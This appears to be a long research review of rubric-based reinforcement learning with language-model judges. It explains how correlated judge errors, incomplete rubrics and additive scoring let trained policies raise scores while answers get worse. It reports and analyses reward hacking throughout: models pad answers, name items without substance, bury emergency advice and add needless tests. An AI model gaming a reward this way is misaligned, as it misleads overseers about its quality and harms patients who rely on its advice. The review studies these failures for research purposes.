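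A bonus for one easily detected feature is a much simpler target than a real judge's errors. The 0.5 bonus is also large, though the order of the starting steps stayed the same for bonuses between 0.3 and 1.0. CHERRL measures quality with a rubric score that also comes from a language model, so it reveals the planted bias but not the judge's other biases.

### When the panel is wrong too

The exploitation rate has the same weakness because it counts a credit as undeserved whenever the panel of language models unanimously rejects it.

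Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's grades with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this test the panel is no better than the judge it checked. When the two disagree, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, and some of the strong judge's 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, since it scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

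Using three models from different companies as judges helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three language-model judges from other companies repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, a cheap classifier that picks a verdict without writing reasoning. Independent judges would have repeated about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors.

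Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the overlap. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, where independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Other panels have done somewhat better or worse. Ten judges were worth about 3.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families.

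With Kohli's correlation, a panel of three judges is equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide to the panel Mahmoud and colleagues used. One of that panel's members, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as both training judges.

Shared errors could bias the exploitation rate in either direction. If the training judge and the panel both accept a vague sentence, the undeserved credit isn't counted. If all three panel members are stricter than a doctor would be, the count includes credits that the policy deserved. The comparison with experts can't rule out either problem for the trained policies, because it used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which weren't trained against these judges.

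## Why can an answer that meets more criteria be a worse answer?

A reply to the warfarin question could earn all 30 points and still be dangerous. Suppose it meets all five criteria because it advises against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk, names paracetamol, lists the warning signs and leaves out aspirin, but it also tells the user to skip that evening's warfarin as a precaution. Missed doses can let a clot form, but none of the criteria covers them, so a judge that applies the rubric perfectly has to give this reply full marks.

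### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical model they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The three leading models of their reference panel compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

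The two methods' verdicts were almost unrelated. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions, and the winners matched on 27.8% of those. Unrelated verdicts would have matched on about 26.6%, given how often each model won under each method.

In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
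| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges rated the trained model higher for completeness and lower for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The pattern was similar but much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 and the two methods picked the same winner 58.5% of the time.

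Each of these settings had only one training run, so some of the effect could be specific to that run. But Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same small model on the same medical questions with a different judge, and the result was even more lopsided. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer in 3.1% of comparisons. The average answer had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

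One of those answers was to a person who asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model gave a reasonable reply, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started answering again under a new heading. By the end, it had recommended the same antihistamine, cetirizine, four times. A presence-based rubric does not deduct points for the three repeats.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

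Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that an answer can meet more criteria and still be worse because no rubric can list every possible flaw. A doctor can write down the facts, warnings and advice that a reply about warfarin should contain, but not every way the reply might mislead, ramble or get something slightly wrong.

To see how lopsided the rubrics were, researchers had a language model sort 12,956 RubricHub criteria by what the judge has to check. RubricHub gives points for avoiding a fault instead of deducting them for committing it, so a criterion that checks for the absence of a fault might read "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

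| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
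| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which a model can often add with one stock sentence about seeing a doctor. It declined most on avoiding unwanted content, but the scoring barely penalized this. On a 100-point scale, the improvement on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points, while the decline on absence-based ones subtracted less than 0.2.

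HealthBench is less lopsided, with presence-based criteria carrying 76.1% of its weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%. After training, the policy met 49.3% of the presence-based criteria, up from 40.6%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met barely changed (71.2% to 70.9%). The smaller imbalance is consistent with the smaller drop in quality on HealthBench, but two rubric collections are too few to establish a trend.

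The shortage of weight on absence-based criteria seems to be only part of the explanation. When Ryu and colleagues had a language model increase those weights, the trained model's share of wins rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and its answers were still more than 9,000 characters long. In another run, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, which brought the share of wins to 4.3%.

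These results count against the simplest version of the explanation. They don't refute the broader idea that rubrics miss most faults, because putting extra weight on the faults a rubric names adds no penalty for the others. The two general criteria do cover the unnamed faults, but they are all-or-nothing, so an answer with one unnecessary sentence fails the first criterion just as an answer with fifty does. If every answer in a group fails, the criterion has no effect on training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the problem comes more from adding up points than from gaps in the list.

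### More claims bring more false claims

Over training, the average answer in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. An answer that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong, even if the model is as careful as before. If each claim independently has probability $p$ of being false, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one false claim is

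$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false. A reply with 10 claims has 0.5 false claims on average and a 40% chance of at least one. A reply with 28 claims has 1.4 false claims on average and a 76% chance of at least one.

To check for this pattern, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in answers to the same questions at eight points in training, and compared each question only with itself. (Pooling all the questions would hide the effect, because hard questions have both lower rubric scores and more errors.)

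| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As the policy met more presence-based criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same. The answers seem to have become wordier without becoming less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations can't show that the rubric caused this. Any two things that both rise during training will be correlated across its stages, even if neither affects the other.

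The share of false claims can also rise with length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), 94.5% of the claims in a model's 100-word biographies were accurate, compared with 90.5% in its biographies of about 500 words. If there are ten claims per 100 words, a short biography would contain about half a false claim on average, and a long one nearly five.

In an example from Ryu and colleagues, a rubric-trained model made a correct answer worse by adding a check. The question asks for the work that a force does on a particle going once around a circle. The model reached the right answer, $2\pi$, in five steps. It then added a verification step that wrongly described the force field as conservative, which would make the work zero. The model flagged the contradiction, explained it away, and repeated $2\pi$.

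Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on rubrics for following complicated instructions. The number of test answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average length fell from 1,097 tokens to 733. Experts chose about seven criteria per request, and the biggest gains were in style, phrasing and format. Unlike a question about a cough, requests like these may set limits that a padded answer would break.

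### The total can rise while one part falls

A quality may get worse during training even though the rubric scores it. Suppose a rubric gives 60 of its 100 points to reasoning and 10 to communication. If a policy's reasoning score rises from 50% to 60% while its communication score drops from 80% to 50%, it gains 6 points and loses 3. The total goes up, so training reinforces the change.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that as a 4-billion-parameter model trained on RubricHub's chat questions, its total score kept rising while its score for communication style stayed flat. They had sorted the criteria into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. Within the communication style group, the score on criteria about conciseness fell steadily.

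The researchers also calculated the part of each group's score that the other groups' scores did not predict. By this measure, communication style and factual reliability declined. This is weaker evidence than the fall in conciseness, because a score that stays flat while related scores rise also appears as a decline once the predicted part is subtracted.

A test outside the rubric suggests that the loss mattered. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, the policy's win rate rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, then averaged 67.4% over the last third of training. In that period, its average answer grew from 3,744 characters to 5,180. The policy lost part of its improvement by optimizing for the rubric score, but it still finished well ahead of the untrained model.

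### When the criteria conflict

Conciseness and completeness often conflict, and many rubrics don't specify which should take priority. In a simple example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), someone asks how to get to campus. One answer suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option.

| Criterion | Longer answer | Shorter answer | Weights favouring detail | Weights favouring brevity |
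|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights and loses by the same margin with the second. If the rubric gives no weights, it doesn't determine a winner, however accurately the judge marks each criterion. A judge that picks one anyway is using its own priorities.

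Pan and colleagues tested how often a model judge picks a winner when criteria conflict. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of short answers, each answer better than the other on at least one criterion, and showed it every pair in both orders. The instructions gave no rule for settling conflicts. The model named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, including 119 (29.8% of all judgments) without giving the priority it had used. When it was instructed to name a winner only if that answer was at least as good on every criterion, it never named one when the criteria conflicted.

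Smaller models followed instructions less reliably. The researchers gave six of them, running without step-by-step reasoning, the correct verdict on each criterion and explicitly told them not to settle conflicts by majority. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. With a typical RubricHub rubric, a judge that picks winners this way would tend to favor the longer answer, since most of the criteria reward including something.

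So stating the rule largely solves the problem for a capable judge, but the strict rule doesn't always produce a winner. In a large set of human comparisons, it did so for only 78% of pairs. Pan and colleagues then allowed a limited range of weights, which settled another 2.5% of pairs. These added verdicts disagreed with the human rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the pairs that needed no weights.

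In a weighted sum, the weights determine how every conflict between criteria is resolved, but the person who set them may never have considered whether three minor facts should outweigh a clear recommendation. In the best method of Gunjal and colleagues, the judge gives a single overall score and is free to decide how to resolve such conflicts.

### Do the judges simply dislike long answers?

The rubric-free panel also had to set priorities, because Mahmoud and colleagues let it decide how to weigh the five qualities. The untrained model's win therefore depends on how much the trained model's loss of conciseness counts against its gain in completeness. A sceptic could say that the panel just prefers short answers, and that a patient who wants a thorough explanation would choose the trained model.

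The panel's instructions give this objection some force. Conciseness is one of the five qualities. Factual correctness is scored by the number of false claims, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same share of errors therefore gets a lower mark for correctness. A long list with several mistakes is also supposed to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, where a patient may act on any single claim, but it helps explain why the correctness rating fell even though the share of false claims didn't rise.

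Ryu and colleagues trained nine versions of the medical model with different rewards and reported each version's answer length and win rate against the untrained model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The rank correlation between length and win rate is −0.93, so versions with longer answers tended to win less often. But longer answers also had a smaller share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, with a correlation of −0.97 between length and that share. We therefore can't tell from these data whether GPT-5.4 was reacting to the length itself or to the unnecessary or incorrect sentences.

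A more troubling problem is that the result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. One of the nine models, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons. When Ryu and colleagues instead used a judge prompt from earlier research, the same model won 88.6%. They didn't include the models trained only on rubric coverage in this second test, so it is unknown whether the 3.1% result would also change.

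Other evidence suggests that length isn't the full explanation. Two of the nine models wrote answers about 45% longer than the untrained model's, and GPT-5.4 preferred these longer answers in 65% and 68% of comparisons. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a more direct test. A rubric-trained medical model scored 26.0 on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training, while the untrained model scored 54.1. Training with a lower length limit made the rubric-trained model's answers 42% shorter but raised its score only to 27.1. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't entirely rule out length as a cause.

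The same researchers ran comparisons without a rubric in four subjects, with three training runs in each. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

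The medical result is the most secure because both judges agree with the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues. In writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model, so a rubric-trained model does not always lose. In science, the two judges reached almost opposite verdicts, and a researcher who used either judge alone would have reported a clear finding.

None of these studies had people compare the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked its main judge against physicians' grades on individual HealthBench criteria, and the judge agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65). But agreement on single criteria doesn't show which whole answer a doctor or patient would prefer.

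Asking people which answer they prefer would help but wouldn't be enough. The forecasters who rated one another's explanations gave long ones too much credit, and patients might do the same. A better experiment would include the trained model's answer cut to the length of the untrained model's, and the untrained model's answer padded to the length of the trained model's. Doctors who didn't know which model wrote each answer could count its errors and omissions. Each patient could read one version and then say what they would do next, which would show whether they had found the important advice.

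Whose judgments are used also matters. Pan and colleagues used comparisons in which four people had each judged the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then picked an overall winner. When they predicted a person's choice from that person's own three judgments, naming a winner only where the judgments didn't conflict, they were wrong 0.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 28.8% when they used the other three people's average judgments on the same comparisons. A panel of doctors could establish which answer contains more mistakes, but its average preference might be a poor guide to how much detail a particular patient wants.

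## Can points for easy criteria make up for a missed decision?

Suppose someone with a sudden, severe headache asks a model for advice, and the rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Four concern triage (how urgently the person needs care), including one for an emergency referral. Three concern possible causes, and three general advice. Answer A meets all four triage criteria and one other. Answer B leaves out the emergency referral but meets eight of the other nine criteria.

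| Answer | Triage (of 4) | Causes (of 3) | Advice (of 3) | Weighted sum | Complete groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B with one more piece of advice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Under additive aggregation, B wins easily because of compensation, meaning that points from any criterion can replace points lost on any other. The last column uses a different rule, in which a group of criteria earns its points only if the answer meets all of them. A then beats B, but B can overtake A again by adding a reminder to drink water. Grouping prevents compensation within a group but not between groups.

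Extra weight for the referral would also help, but it would have to be worth more than four ordinary criteria before A beat B, and more in a longer rubric. The written weights may not be the real ones either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that a criterion's influence also depends on how sharply the judge separates answers that meet it from answers that don't. With yes-or-no verdicts, the effective weight is

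$$w_k\,\big[P(\text{credited}\mid\text{met}) - P(\text{credited}\mid\text{not met})\big]$$

Say a judge credits "mentions drinking water" 95% of the time when it is there and 5% when it isn't, and credits "makes the referral clear" 80% of the time when the referral is clear and 40% when it isn't. At equal weights, the water criterion counts more than twice as much (0.90 against 0.40). Correcting for this made rankings worse in most of the paper's tests. The paper also defines the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, which would make B better than A.

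A minimum score doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues worry about answers that collect isolated points while omitting key safety checks, so their *ClinConsensus* score gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than a set number of criteria. With a minimum of six, A would get nothing and B would still get credit. Making a criterion mandatory solves the problem for that criterion. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, failing one mandatory criterion sets the whole reward to zero. But someone has to identify the mandatory criteria in advance, and one mistaken verdict can reduce a good answer's score to zero.

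### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, argues that compensation is the main reason rubric training can make medical answers worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, using a weighted sum as the reward. They then graded its answers to HealthBench questions in two ways.

Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which most papers report. Appropriateness is the score on its physician-consensus criteria. According to *RubricsTree* (2026), the consensus criteria describe behaviour on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and responding properly to uncertainty. The policy trained on neither set, but the coverage criteria are more similar to the checklists it did train on.

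Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs, and also in a model twice the size (62.5 to 29.5). When the researchers repeated the training and checked every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first check.

The size of the fall depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points and appropriateness fell by only 8.2, so a developer who used that judge would have seen a much better trade-off.

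One test question reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other requires the model to find out what it needs to know about the baby or give advice for each likely situation. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. So the answer sometimes contains the "missed decision", but where a frightened parent may not find it.

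Results on tests with known answers are less consistent. The trained model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, but the larger model's score barely changed. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a bigger drop in another rubric-trained medical model, whose score on a difficult exam fell from 22.4 to 17.6 while its score on HealthBench's hard questions rose from 9.5 to 33.2.

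### What an edit earns before any training

The researchers also looked for the incentive directly, without training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to mimic what trained policies do, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Their proposed fix, ProRubric, groups the criteria and rewrites each group as a paragraph.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
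|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops its key advice but names one more item scores about 6 points higher than the original. Deleting the advice lowers the score by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changes it. The needless test loses no points because no criterion forbids it.

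The paper explains the incentive with a little calculus. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$. Under a sum, raising $p_i$ always earns reward at the same rate, the criterion's share of the total weight. The policy can therefore gain most cheaply from whatever is easiest to add. If criterion $i$ belongs to a group with weight $W_g$ out of a total $W$, and the criteria are independent, the rate becomes

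$$\frac{W_g}{W}\prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the rest of the group. In the headache example, every criterion has a rate of 0.1 under the sum. With grouping, the rate for the referral is 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05 if the policy meets each of the other triage criteria half the time, and 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Isolated items earn little, and the last missing piece of a nearly complete group earns a lot.

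But the edit test doesn't show that grouping increases the penalty for a missed decision. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 0.8 points with grouping and 0.9 without it. A likely reason is that most of the untrained model's groups were already incomplete, so they had no credit left to lose. Grouping did clearly remove the reward for dropping names.

### Changing one thing at a time

ProRubric turns a checklist into two to five groups. For a question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it reduced 32 criteria to four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Each group also has a failure clause, which sets out when the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. The emergency group fails if the answer omits either a recommendation for urgent evaluation or advice on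 whether to eat or drink, so an answer that recommends going straight to hospital can still lose all 59 points.

To find out what causes the fall in appropriateness, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with many versions of the reward:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
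| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a weak drift penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
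| ProRubric, failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

The evidence against aggregation comes from the two rows that leave the criteria unchanged. Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, recovered 10.7. Coverage rose in both cases, so the policies hadn't simply learned less.

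Shorter answers recovered almost nothing. The new weights, which tripled the critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, didn't help either. A stronger reweighting might still work. If the original weights were equal, tripling raised the critical criteria from about 14% of the positive weight to about 38%, so most of the points were still for other criteria.

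The strong drift penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, restored most of the appropriateness. The researchers discount this result because the policy had nearly stopped learning, and its coverage and length do resemble the untrained model's. Combining ProRubric with a weak penalty raised appropriateness to 48.0, higher than with either alone and 20 points higher than the sum with the same penalty. However, coverage was 30.5, below the 35.0 that ProRubric reached without the penalty. With the strong penalty, ProRubric's lead in appropriateness over the sum shrank to 4.3 points, below the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

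They also argue that the training data can't be at fault, because a model that imitated RubricHub's published answers scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model. This evidence is weaker because GPT-5.1 wrote those answers, and the small model may have picked up the much stronger model's judgment about what to tell a patient.

### The loss that remains

With ProRubric, the model still scored 17 points lower than it did before training. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the coverage criteria. But the appropriateness criteria test for clear referrals and relevant questions, which a patient needs more than a few extra facts.

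The paper attributes the remaining loss to compensation between groups. In the car-accident rubric, an answer that fails the emergency group and completes the other three still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. But the last row of the table counts against this explanation, because appropriateness was still only 36.9 with all criteria in one group, where no other group could make up for a failure. However, that version had a weak training signal, since all the answers to a question got the same reward about two thirds of the time.

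The number of criteria may be part of the problem. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each, and an answer that meets them all will be long however the points are combined. The policies trained on grouped criteria or an overall score all wrote at least three times as much as the untrained model.

All of these scores come from language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could favour ProRubric when the same model grades the results. This effect is probably not large, because appropriateness fell by less than 2 points in the one run where a different model wrote the groups. The choice of judge matters more. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the ProRubric model over the untrained one in 67% of the cases it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model in 80%.

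### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the training in three other subjects, where they measured appropriateness with four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user, leaves out useless or repeated material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. The last two columns show how much an addition raised the weighted-sum reward in the edit test.

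| Subject | Untrained model | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Answer quality fell most in medicine, where naming an item also earned the most credit. In science, naming an item earned nothing. One criterion, for example, requires a threshold energy derived from a particular physical quantity, and naming terms doesn't supply a derivation. Science answers got worse because the trained model added real material that nobody had asked for. On one set of science questions, it dealt with the main request slightly more often than before training, but its pass rate for leaving out useless material fell by about 35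 percentage points.

The writing results don't fit the theory. The summed score rewarded unrequested substance about as much in writing as in dialogue, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points. The researchers don't explain why. Perhaps an essay or a story has room for extra material that a reply about a fever doesn't. The untrained model also started lowest in writing, so it had the most to gain there. An edit test that finds a reward for padding is therefore not enough to predict that training will make answers worse.

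The case for aggregation is also weakest in science. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria recovered the whole loss in the one run reported. The science rubrics are much shorter than the others (7.5 criteria on average, against 27 to 32), so the difference may come from the rubrics rather than the subject.

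### Credit for a step whose foundation failed

In the headache example, B's general advice deserved its points, but in other cases some points should not count at all. Suppose a rubric gives credit for the right diagnosis and for explaining how the evidence supports it. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and a well-organised explanation may still get the explanation points. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion adds a reward or penalty even though the condition that makes it relevant is absent. This can happen even when the judge assesses each criterion correctly.

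Their remedy, GEAR, uses a language model to mark which criteria depend on which. If the judge gives a criterion a score $p$, and its prerequisite has an adjusted score $q$, the criterion counts as

$$p\,\big[q + (1-q)\lambda\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. They set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only in certain situations. If the diagnosis scores 0.1 and the explanation 0.9, a strong link cuts the explanation's credit to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

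Lv and colleagues trained two small models and tested them on medical, legal and writing tasks. The average score was 66.5 with a plain sum and 73.3 with GEAR. A strict version, which removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, scored only about 64. They blame noisy verdicts, since one mistake about a prerequisite cancels the credit for everything that depends on it. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

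These are mostly gains in rubric scores, and the human judges assessed how well answers fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct. Lv and colleagues didn't measure anything like appropriateness, so we don't know whether GEAR would prevent the fall described above. GEAR also removes some credit that answers deserve. In a sample labelled by people, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, compared with 23% for the strict version.

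### Is the rubric incomplete, or is the sum at fault?

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar reversal on incomplete rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on things to include and little on faults to avoid. Their evidence was correlational, and they left experiments such as reweighting for later. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran such experiments, and its results with grouped criteria show that how criteria are combined matters in medicine. If missing criteria were the whole explanation, grouping the existing ones should have made no difference.

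Other results from the same paper support Mahmoud and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping, and coverage didn't fall. The researchers don't count this as part of their repair, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to present it as a general solution, but the gain is also what the incompleteness view predicts, since the original rubrics lacked something physicians cared about and adding it helped.

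Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to medical rubrics with little success, but long answers nearly always fail those criteria. The judge passed 46% of the untrained model's answers on the new criterion here, so the criterion could separate better answers from worse ones. It mostly penalised padding. Adding rubric terms to an answer raised the failure rate from 54% to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%.

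ProRubric's failure clauses also blur the distinction between changing the criteria and changing how they are combined. The paper says it changes only how they are combined, but it added the clauses because no criterion forbade burying the decision or adding a needless test, so the clauses are in effect new criteria. Removing most of them lowered the score by 2.3 points, so they account for only a small part of ProRubric's gain in medicine. Lv and colleagues found a larger effect from wording. When they wrote the prerequisites into the criteria and went back to a plain sum, the average score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of GEAR's improvement.

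The two explanations are compatible, and both seem partly right. The extra criterion added 8.2 points to the plain sum, and ProRubric added 10.8. If the two faults were entirely separate, fixing both would bring appropriateness to 45.0, but the researchers measured 43.1. Neither explanation accounts for the remaining 11 points of the original loss.

A developer is unlikely to notice the aggregation problem by testing a rubric on existing answers. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and combined them in four ways, including new weights and a tree of sub-scores. Across the four, the better answer won in 72.2% to 73.2% of pairs with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. The models behind those answers hadn't been trained to collect easy points from these rubrics, so the choice of formula made little difference.

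## What does rubric scoring do to calibration?

Suppose a patient describes a rash, and a model thinks there is a 30% chance that it is shingles. The rubric gives 5 points for naming the right condition. Whether the model should name shingles depends on what a wrong guess costs. If a correct claim earns $w$ points, a wrong one loses $c$ and silence earns nothing, then a claim with probability $p$ of being right earns on average $pw - (1-p)c$. This is above zero when

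$$p > \frac{c}{w+c}$$

| Points lost for a wrong claim | Naming a condition pays if confidence is above | Average points for the 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.5 |
| 5 | 50% | −2.0 |
| 15 | 75% | −9.0 |

Without a penalty for wrong guesses, any guess that might be right raises the model's expected score, and the model can make several. If it names three conditions with 30%, 25% and 20% chances of being right, its expected score is 3.75 points.

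Most rubrics are close to the top row, because their few penalties apply only to the mistakes they name. HealthBench has more penalties than most, but none is larger than 10 points. For a fact worth 10 points, a single penalty of that size can't raise the threshold above 50%. A doctor might want to be 95% sure before stating a dose, which would require a 190-point penalty.

### Why guessing wins most tests

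Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive is a large part of why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

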